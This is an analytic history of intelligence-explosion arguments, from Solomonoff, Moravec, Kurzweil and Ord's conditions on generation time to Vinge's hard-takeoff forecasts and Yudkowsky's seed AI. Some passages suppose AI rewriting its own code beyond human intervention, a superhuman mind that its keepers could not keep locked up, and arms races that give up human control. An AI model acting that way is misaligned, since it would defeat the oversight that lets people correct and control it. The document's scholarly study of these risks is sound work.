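Eugene Leitl (1996) attacked the starting assumption in the same thread on 18 November. He wrote that ordinary computers were already close to saturation, since the speed at which they could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a stop at the limits of printing circuits with light, and then a wait for nanotechnology. He added that much of the extra speed was useless because programs had grown to absorb it, and that his home computer two generations earlier had started in about a second. He was replying to Michael Lorrey (1996), who had written earlier that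 day that computing was still on its usual trend of doubling every 18 months.

Computing power has grown enormously since then, so Leitl was wrong that growth was about to stall, though he was right that the next big gains would come from parallel machines, which now run the largest AI models. His picture of jumps and waits also points to a weakness in the series. Yudkowsky treated the whole two years as thinking time, but part of it goes into building factories and making chips, which involves chemical processes that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

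Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996) used the 18-month figure himself in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*. He estimated that a brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that computers of the time performed 10^12. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and the new series (18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on) would add three more years. He put the date at about 2025. In the same message he called these arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because bacteria that keep doubling in a dish do not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

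### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how far he could weaken the assumptions before the infinity disappeared. He used *W* for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, and at first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that *V* = exp(*W*). If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research, they add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and the result is a singularity. Adding steady human work changes the early part of the curve but does not remove the singularity.

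Moravec considered *V* = exp(*W*) much too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and found that a singularity still occurs if speed grows only as the square of knowledge, but that growth is merely exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge. He had expected no singularity between these two cases, and was surprised to find one in at least one intermediate case.

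Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found when growth produces a singularity. If a quantity *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*^*p*, its growth is exponential when *p* = 1. If *p* is even slightly larger than 1, *y* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes 1 unit of time when *p* = 2, 10 when *p* = 1.1, and 100 when *p* = 1.01. A singularity in the equations is therefore not, by itself, evidence that rapid change is about to happen.

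The same mathematics determines whether a series like Yudkowsky's adds up to a finite time. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and later generations need the same amount of thinking. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These get shorter forever, but their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the sum is about 3.3 years, and there is a singularity. For the sum to be finite, speed has to grow faster than a threshold just above *n*, which Moravec gave as *n* × log *n* × log(log *n*) and so on, with ever more nested logarithms.

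Even in the series that never ends, the machines in the example would reach about their 12,000th generation after twenty years and be about 12,000 times as fast as the first.

In the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and growing numbers of computers and people are hard to coordinate. Another subscriber saw a more serious problem in that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. But economists have their own reasons for avoiding infinities. Sandberg describes a paper that rejected every equation except the exponential one, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He replies that no model has to hold forever.

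World population is an example of how singular growth can end in practice. Sandberg reports that several researchers found a good fit between past population and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but that population has departed from the curve since 1970. The good fit over a long stretch of history did not indicate when the curve would fail.

Kurzweil preferred a type of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He called this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

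Kurzweil's doubling times also shrink, but on a fixed schedule. In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of the community roughly halves the time to the next one, so the halvings come faster and faster. A doubling time that halves once every ten years never reaches zero. Starting from one year in 2001, it would fall to six months in 2011, three months in 2021 and about a day in the 2080s. Kurzweil accordingly wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though they would look infinite to people today. He later argued that it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

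Sandberg finds a weak point in Kurzweil's equations, which assume that the resources available for computing grow exponentially regardless of what happens to knowledge. But new knowledge also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can afford more computers. Sandberg shows that if resources responded to knowledge at all, Kurzweil's equations would produce a singularity too. Kurzweil gave another reason for his preferred form in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge. He suggested that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. A network of *n* people is then worth *n* log *n*, and growth in proportion to *n* log *n* is double exponential. This is a reasonable guess about networks, but he gave little evidence that research works the same way.

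### Ord's condition on generation time

The equations of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil all describe smooth growth, in which every small improvement immediately begins to produce further improvements. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that the infinities depend heavily on this assumption.

He begins with the smooth case. Let *S* be the capability of an AI, and let *f*(*S*) be how fast it improves at that level. A small gain d*S* then takes a time of d*S*/*f*(*S*), and growth is singular if these times add up to a finite total as *S* goes to infinity. For *f*(*S*) = *S*², starting at 1, going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and the total is 1. For *f*(*S*) = *S*, every doubling takes equally long and the total is infinite. For *f*(*S*) = *S* log *S*, doublings get shorter, but too slowly for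 the total to be finite, which gives Kurzweil's double exponential. In smooth models, only a narrow range of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential without being singular.

Real feedback comes in steps, and the length of a step is the generation time. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Likewise, an AI that designs a better training method gets no benefit from it until someone has trained a new model.

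If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 1 and adds the square of its current capability in every generation. If it grew continuously by the same rule, its capability would reach infinity after 1 unit of time. In steps, its capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and remains finite after every generation. With a generation time of one week, it would still grow more than three-million-fold in five weeks.

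For growth in steps to be singular, Ord proves that two conditions must both hold:

1. The generation times, added together without end, must have a finite sum. Infinitely many generations then fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts.
2. The improvements, added together without end, must have no limit, so that the AI eventually passes every level.

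Both conditions are necessary. If the gains stay below some ceiling, even infinitely many generations achieve little, and if only finitely many generations fit before a given date, the gains cannot become unlimited by then. Together the conditions are sufficient, because an AI that goes through infinitely many generations by some date, with unlimited gains, must pass every finite level before that date.

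The condition on time is harder to meet than the condition on gains. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy it, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, although they also shrink towards zero. The gains can be tiny and can even shrink, as long as their sum grows without limit.

Ord gives two examples that show how little singular growth has to do with speed. In one, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of a year, and each generation multiplies the AI's capability *S* by 2^*S*. In the other, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to its capability. (Ord doesn't specify a unit of time, so the years are only for illustration.)

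Only the second AI has a singularity, but the first AI's explosion is far more abrupt for anyone living through it. If the first starts at 1, its capability after four generations, or about two years and a month, is a number with 620 digits. The second gains only about 225 points in ninety years, then reaches infinity about ten years later.

Ord also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. An AI that quadruples its capability in each two-month generation has the same doubling time as one that doubles it in each one-month generation. If every generation takes a month and each gain is much larger than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Shrinking doubling times, the main evidence Kurzweil offered, therefore can't show that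 a singularity is coming.

Yudkowsky's series satisfies Ord's conditions because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Ord credits the argument to Solomonoff and retells it with a first doubling of two years, but Solomonoff's own figure was four years, which would make the series last eight. But the generation time has to keep shrinking to zero. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a similar loop in which AI systems keep shortening the time needed to train their successors, and Ord expects that time to reach a minimum that nobody can reduce.

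### Phases and ceilings

Some loops are much shorter than others. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Improving the main training process for a language model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model, which controls its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could drive an explosion alone, since a model that only rewrites the software around it would soon run out of useful changes. If the longer loops have a minimum length, he thinks an explosion could go through four phases:

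0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the human pace.
1. AI does more and more of the work. The generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
3. The AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

Adding a minimum doubling time to Yudkowsky's series shows the middle phases. Say the first doubling takes 21 months of thinking and three months of manufacturing, and faster computers shorten only the thinking. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, approaching three months each, so computer speed never becomes infinite. Computers are about a thousand times faster after six years, and from then on they get about sixteen times faster every year.

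Ord lists several places where the ceiling could be:

- There may be a limit to intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unbalanced game and could not predict every chaotic system.
- There may be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of resources can support, and the solar system has only one star.
- Silicon chips may have a limit far below what physics allows.
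- Neural networks may have a limit far below that of the best possible algorithms.
- The available training data may lack information that some skills need, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
- The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop the process before any of these limits apply.

Two explosions could end at very different levels. One that exhausted what neural networks can do on existing chips might fall far short of the all-knowing machine people often imagine. Chalmers, like Hutter, doubts that humans are already close to the limits.

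The choice of measure can create an infinity where nothing dramatic is happening, just as a change of scale can make a chess program's progress look unlimited. If an AI's accuracy rises from 99 to 100 percent, the average number of tasks between its mistakes becomes infinite. Ord applies this to the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, a popular measure based on how long a task takes a person and whether an AI can complete it. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

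### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord's result removes the main reason to expect Solomonoff's last six weeks to happen as the equations describe. It doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, which depends largely on how short the minimum generation time is. If manufacturing in the adjusted version of Yudkowsky's series took one day instead of three months, computers would eventually double in speed every day and become a thousand times faster every ten days, though there would still be no singularity. An AI that improved mainly through software might have a very short minimum, since nobody would have to build anything, but it would have to find large enough improvements without new chips.

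Early measurements would not settle whether AI was heading for a singularity because, as Ord points out, that depends on the whole course of its growth, including parts nobody has seen yet. Suppose an AI's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, and a smooth model of the usual kind would predict a singularity. But if the growth rate simply kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year, and there would never be a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much further the self-improvement loop could speed up.

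Even a constant speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. But if superintelligence were ten years of ordinary research beyond human-level AI, reaching it would still take a year, so the speedup alone wouldn't produce a hard takeoff.

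## Vinge's forecasts from 1993 to 2005

Vinge argued from an analogy with evolution, whereas Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec worked out the speed of a takeoff from equations or series. As Vinge notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He presented a much fuller version in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", meaning a point beyond which people's models of the future stop working because beings more intelligent than people are driving events. He didn't mean that anything becomes infinite.

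### Four routes and a hardware trend

In the 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways in which technology could produce superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman being.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
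- Biologists improve the human brain.

The number of routes made Vinge more confident, since only one has to work. He called the second and third routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely much easier than pure AI, because people already have working minds to build on.

Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. The first three routes depend on hardware, and in notes written in 2003 for a reprint of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) added that the biological route does too, though indirectly. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range of dates, 2005 to 2030.

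Nobody knew how much computing power a brain has. Vinge cited an August 1992 workshop where most people agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032), nearly the same range as Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, a gap that would take 15 years to close if computing power doubled every 18 months. Another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion, which would take 50 years. Vinge wrote that in that case there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress could level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

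He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so the first self-aware machines would probably run on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. This delay could make a takeoff more abrupt. If the software arrives when a large computer already has a hundred times the power of a brain, the new program might think a hundred times faster than a person from its first day, and so do ten years of thinking in about five weeks.

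### The argument from evolution

Vinge wrote that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every change on living creatures in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action and reject bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations much faster than people can, and he saw no reason why the resulting minds wouldn't create still more intelligent ones in even less time.

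Vinge concluded that the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. The first event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. Within "a month or two (or a day or two)" of that event, the human era would be over.

If the step from people to computers brought a thousandfold speedup, a year's work would take about nine hours and a century's work about five weeks. But the analogy gives no reason to expect any particular factor. Simulation can also replace trial and error only where the simulator is accurate. Engineers can test a bridge on a computer because people have already measured how steel behaves, but a simulation of an untested drug is much less reliable.

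Vinge called a mind that is like a person's but faster "weakly superhuman", and one that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". He doubted that anyone could keep a weakly superhuman mind locked up if it ran a million times faster than its keepers, because it would get through a year of thought in about half a minute of their time. But like Walsh, he doubted that speed alone could give a dog any human insight. The comparison with evolution mostly supports the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

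### The 1998 discussion

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) describes how he tried to get people to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each commenter, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list in September.

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that faster hardware would soon make it weakly superhuman, but he argued that it would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. He saw no reason why it would quickly become qualitatively more intelligent, since human researchers already had human-level intelligence and had not managed this themselves. He also doubted that a superintelligence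 could transform the world in days or weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show.

More's comparison with human researchers is weaker than his point about experiments. Researchers can't copy their own brains, or edit them and test the result, but an AI could do both with its program. Vinge remarked that most people he met had the opposite doubt. They found human-level machines hard to believe in, but accepted that superhuman ones would soon follow. Vinge only referred More back to the comparison with evolution on the speed of the transition, and said he hoped for a slow one, which would be far safer. Yudkowsky gave More a fuller answer on the mailing list.

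In his own comment, Hanson returned to his 1996 objection that getting smarter might get harder, and added evidence for it. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, because the design work had become harder too. He also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which makes the economy larger but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster afterward.

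When the open discussion began, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that timing was now the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that technology might produce superhuman minds and an unimaginable world within a billion years. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the unimaginable world within a few years of them. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's argument was that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. Hanson saw two problems with this, if economic growth is the right measure of progress:

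- Growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran no faster.
- Computer processors had become much faster over the past century, but growth had hardly sped up.

Finney replied that faster computers might do little for progress until they passed some threshold. He suggested that the world's computers still had too little power compared with all the world's brains. In a few decades they would have more, and if they could also solve problems as people do, the world's problem-solving ability might grow thousands or millions of times over. Hanson answered that even if progress depended on total computing power, that power would double only about every two years at existing rates. A thousandfold increase would then take twenty years, which is a soft takeoff. This assumes, however, that machines wouldn't speed up the improvement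 of computers, whereas in Solomonoff's equations they do.

The record that Hanson cited comes from a time when computers did only part of the work. If computers do 20 percent of the work in a research project and people do the rest, even infinitely fast computers would make the project only 1.25 times faster. The limit rises to 10 times if computers do 90 percent of the work, and to 100 times if they do 99 percent. The past century therefore gives little information about what happens once machines can do all the work. It does suggest that the last few tasks that need people or have to wait for the physical world will largely determine the speed.

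Hanson's objection also has less force against an explosion that doesn't depend on faster processors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether, once AI has automated AI research, AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, on a constant amount of hardware. Vinge's forecast was more exposed to the objection because he based it on hardware improvements.

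Finney also thought that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and some people would race ahead while others held back. He called this "social shear". Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the pace of absorption had long limited growth. If he was right, a hard takeoff could happen inside laboratories while the economy changed much more slowly.

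### Vinge's ranking of the outcomes

In a message dated 15 September in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) divided the future into three cases: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. This is an early recorded use of the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", but Vinge had already used both in his replies to the comments, and Hanson quoted those replies on 7 September. "Soft take-off" is older still, since it appears in quotation marks in Hanson's own comment, and *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) shows that the comments were online by 17 August.

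Vinge said it was foolish to bet, but ranked the outcomes from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution".
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines merge into a kind of superorganism. Vinge took this idea from the writer Gregory Stock and expected it to be very gentle.

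Fine-grained distribution means very large numbers of small networked processors built into everyday objects. The outcome Vinge ranked first was therefore a takeoff across a network, rather than one AI in one laboratory overtaking the rest of the world. It could be sudden because the hardware would already be in place. He also saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" from AI. The outcome he ranked second was that nothing would happen at all. The ranking has no probabilities, so he may have thought even the first outcome less likely than not.

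Hanson conceded defeat the same day that he forwarded this message. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a specific analysis to discuss. In Hanson's account, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but treated them as separate from his concept and would not defend them. In another message that month, Hanson told Yudkowsky he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

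This criticism was fair. Vinge's figure for a hard takeoff changed from a few hundred hours in the 2003 notes to a few days or hours in April 2005, and then to perhaps less than 100 hours that September. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, called a hard takeoff plausible, even likely. He had given his reasons in earlier writings, though none of them leads to a specific number of hours: simulation would replace slow trial and error, each new mind would make the next one sooner, and the trigger might be something nobody was watching.

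### How software could prevent a singularity

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that his 1993 essay had left out the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that even with enough hardware, people might be unable to organise it into a mind. He expressed this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so a thousandfold improvement would add only about ten such steps, and a millionfold only about twenty. Vinge admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software, and he did not claim that the law was true.

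If it were true, it would rule out a hard takeoff of the kind Solomonoff described. Let *h* be the number of times that computing power has doubled, and suppose, much as Solomonoff did, that the rate of doubling is proportional to the ability of the artificial researchers. By Murphy's Counterpoint, that ability is proportional to *h*. This gives

d*h*/d*t* = *kh*

where *k* is a constant. The ability of the researchers then grows only exponentially and never reaches infinity. If computing power has already doubled twenty times and now doubles every two years, *h* is 20 and is growing by 0.5 a year, so *k* is 0.025. Research would take about 28 years to become twice as fast.

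Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how this failure might look. Large software projects would collapse more and more spectacularly. Customers would stop paying for faster hardware that no program could properly use, and manufacturers would slow their improvements even without a physical barrier. He called the period that followed the "Age of Failed Dreams".

He also said what would count against this outcome. If programmers kept treating large systems as engineering, with every step specified, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought a singularity was likely. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, listed some of these methods, including neural networks and programming as a form of training or teaching. Developers have since built the leading AI systems by training neural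 networks. Vinge had identified the right sign fourteen years before it could have been tested, around 2012. The result makes his second-ranked scenario much less likely, but it doesn't show that the transition will take hours, since a slow takeoff could use the same methods.

### Why he feared a hard takeoff

Vinge's September 2005 talk had a section headed "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He was hopeful about a soft takeoff, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, because it might be beyond any rational planning. He imagined that a hard takeoff could begin as a side effect of a harmless experiment, as a marketing success that went further than the company intended, or at the climax of an arms race.

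Vinge worried most about an arms race. In his 2003 notes, he described two countries with secret projects to build a superhuman mind. The last few hours of the race might involve as much spying as decades of human espionage, and each side might give up human control to win. In 1998 he had called such a race one of the few developments that could really cause human extinction. When Richard Marshall later asked him, in the interview *time will tell*, which kind of takeoff was more likely, Vinge answered that most of the routes could lead to either kind, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race.

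Vinge did not think bans would help, since every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage. In 2005 he advised encouraging intelligence amplification, and doing so in public. This might not slow the transition, but it would help researchers keep up with events and bring in large numbers of thoughtful people. A friend, Mike Gannis, objected that human brains carry millions of years of violent instincts, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted this as a real danger and hoped to reduce it by spreading the benefits widely, so that no small group became superhuman alone.

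### The window at the end of 2026

In 2004, shortly before the window opened, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a sceptical talk about Vinge's forecast. The Long Now Foundation's *the singularity your future as a black hole* summarises the talk, remarking that it was almost 2005 and the world was "still intelligible". Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still stood by his dates. By then he compared the change to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared over millions of years, and suggested that the coming era might bring as much variety in decades, which is much slower than a takeoff in four days.

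At the end of 2026 the window has four years left, so the forecast has neither come true nor failed. In the summary at the top of the 1993 essay, Vinge made a bolder forecast, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023. Vinge's standard in 2010 required a being that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect, and no AI system yet meets it.

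The absence of a takeoff so far is only weak evidence against a hard one, since Vinge expected a hard takeoff to come without obvious precursors. But the approach to human-level AI has had many precursors, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, which his 1993 essay lists as a symptom. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, most people will have had some warning. How long the transition takes is still unknown, because the event from which Vinge measured it has not yet happened.

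## Yudkowsky's seed AI, 1998 to 2002

More had pointed out that human researchers already have human-level intelligence, yet have not made themselves qualitatively more intelligent. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised to Vinge. He answered that people cannot edit the wiring of their own brains, whereas engineers would design a seed AI from the start to rewrite its own program. On the same day, 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished description of a seed AI, titled *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He reworked the design over the next four years and described it at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002).

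### A program that understands itself

Yudkowsky thought that earlier AI research had failed because researchers kept looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy". He saw a mind as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another, with five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Human programmers would have to build a crude version of all five before self-improvement could achieve much. The resulting mind might be very stupid, but it would be complete, and whatever intelligence it had could help to build the rest.

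A seed AI was therefore never supposed to grow from nothing. Without some general intelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, a program that edits itself is no more than an optimising compiler, a tool that makes programs run faster without changing what they do. He described four stages in how well an AI might understand its own code:

1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the underlying method, as a compiler does.
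2. It knows what a piece of code is for, so it can swap one method for another that serves the same purpose.
3. It can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the code responsible. It can then invent and test alternatives.
4. It has an idea of what intelligence is, and can trace this through its own thinking down to its code and stored data. It can then add a new process that makes it more intelligent.

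Yudkowsky expected the AI to start by improving small parts of itself, using clear performance scores that the programmers supplied. Later it might take over much of the work while people's ideas still produced nearly all the progress. Later still, the AI and the programmers would make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers would be better at it or have more time. Even at the fourth stage, the AI's inventions might be worse than the programmers'.

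Yudkowsky expected a mind made of code to have several advantages over a brain. People have no natural sense for code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. Engineers could give an AI a sense for code comparable to sight, and it might then beat people at programming well before it matched them overall. An AI could also do routine thinking far faster, because neurons fire about 200 times a second while a chip performs billions of steps in sequence in the same time. It could observe and adjust processes that people can't, such as how it stores memories. A project could also put all its hardware into one large mind instead of a team of smaller ones. He wrote that one person's advantage over six chimpanzees is much greater than six people's advantage over one person.

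Hardware was the advantage Yudkowsky could quantify. He cited an estimate that human ancestors took about five million years to evolve a prefrontal cortex six times as large as expected for a primate. By comparison, computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also raise enough money to buy hundreds of times as many computers at once.

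The prediction about programming has held up well. Language models can often complete very large software projects while they are still weaker than people at other work. But they learned to program from examples, without anyone having to build them a special sense for code.

Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, something that stays the same, such as the human brain, adds to a store of material, such as human knowledge, which makes further additions easier. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also change whatever is making them. He did not assume that strong self-improvement would always be faster. A seed AI would start with very limited abilities, so its early progress might be slower than exponential, even if its later progress was much faster.

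### The Transcend Point

The model of self-improvement speed that Yudkowsky posted in 1998 has three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the amount of computing the AI has, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency further.

The Transcend Point is the level at which this loop starts to sustain itself. In the definition Hanson quoted in his reply, each gain in intelligence past that point raises efficiency enough to produce a further gain at least as large. Yudkowsky also described a later "Singularity Point", where the AI can also increase its power by building more hardware.

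He gave no equations for the threshold, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a gain of one point in intelligence lets the AI find improvements worth *k* more points, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

The total is 2 points when *k* is 0.5, 10 points when *k* is 0.9 and 100 points when *k* is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. If *k* rose steadily over many years, the AI's improvements to itself would lead to little further improvement for most of that time, and then to a great deal.

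Yudkowsky predicted a long bottleneck below human level, at the stage where the AI had to understand its own architecture, followed by a sharp "snap" upwards. Once the AI understood its architecture, he expected it to pass human level rapidly and stop only when it was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. Progress would be slow and steady only if people kept intervening or adding power. Otherwise, he argued, each gain either sustains the next or doesn't, and a process is unlikely to stay balanced between the two.

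That is a reasonable argument about an isolated program on a fixed computer. It applies much less to AI progress so far, because people have constantly intervened and added enormous amounts of computing power. It also doesn't show how far a snap would go. If the AI uses up the easiest improvements, *k* falls below 1 again and progress stops, possibly after a modest gain.

The model doesn't include time, either. The value of *k* determines whether the gains continue, but not how long they take, which depends on the generation time. Yudkowsky allowed that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion".

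Yudkowsky (2001) was more definite in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to make a seed AI benevolent. He advised designers to plan for a hard takeoff, which he put at "weeks or hours to superintelligence", much as engineers design a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He also considered an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome. A year later he wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast progress would be after that, which fits the model better than his 2001 forecast.

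He also changed his mind about whether AI could get stuck at human level. In 1998 he partly conceded to More that this level might be a bottleneck for every kind of mind, since all people have roughly the same intelligence. If power and efficiency had exactly the right values, an AI could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky thought it would break through within ten years at most, but he didn't explain the figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so he was in effect assuming that a hundredfold increase would overcome any such bottleneck.

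By 2002 Yudkowsky thought a long stall at human level would be too great a coincidence, because humans are just the first species intelligent enough to wonder about the question, which is no reason to expect a limit there. This is a good argument against a permanent stop at exactly human level, but an AI could still pass through the human range slowly. The argument has also lost some force since then. Developers train language models on human writing, so progress could slow near human level for a reason other than coincidence. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers can take a model past that level, as it did in Go.

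### A hundred times the power of a brain

A hardware overhang exists when computers already have far more power than an AI with good software would need. The AI can then improve a great deal without waiting for new chips. Yudkowsky's 1998 reply to More contains an early form of this argument.

Yudkowsky supposed that programmers might need a hundred times the power of a human brain to run even a crude, almost unconscious seed AI. Twenty years later, it might take up 10 percent of the world's internet and still think extremely slowly. If it then passed the Transcend Point and became as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would need only 1 percent of the power it was using, leaving the rest free. It could run a hundred minds of that size, speed up a single one a hundredfold, or build a larger mind. Yudkowsky expected it to find further ways to become more efficient by the time it had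 used up the free power. Another tenfold improvement would let the same computers support the equivalent of a thousand such minds.

He also considered the opposite case, in which human programmers were more efficient than evolution. Their seed AI might then reach human ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. It would have no spare power and might find no further efficiency, so it could stall at human level for years. In this model, bad programming makes a takeoff more sudden because it leaves more inefficiency for the AI to fix.

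The argument avoids the chip-making delays that weaken Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's own 1996 series. But it depends on a very crude AI finding a hundredfold efficiency gain that its makers had missed. If the makers find the gains first, they will probably do so gradually and use the freed computing power for larger models or more customers as they go. That would leave less of an overhang by the time the AI can improve itself.

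Today's AI has a different kind of overhang, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a hypothetical human-level AI that takes 10^29 operations to train over 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10^22 operations a second. If one copy needed 10^15 operations a second to work at human speed, the training computers could run about 12 million copies on the day training ended. A company could therefore gain a very large AI workforce overnight, even if no copy edited its own code. But it would have to divide the computers between running those copies and training the next model.

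### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky on 8 September, asking what his conclusions were based on, if not comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had designed the seed AI and was explaining how he thought it would work. He thought analogies would mislead because no mind in nature rewrites itself. But nobody had built a seed AI, so the design alone couldn't settle the question, and both men went on to argue from history.

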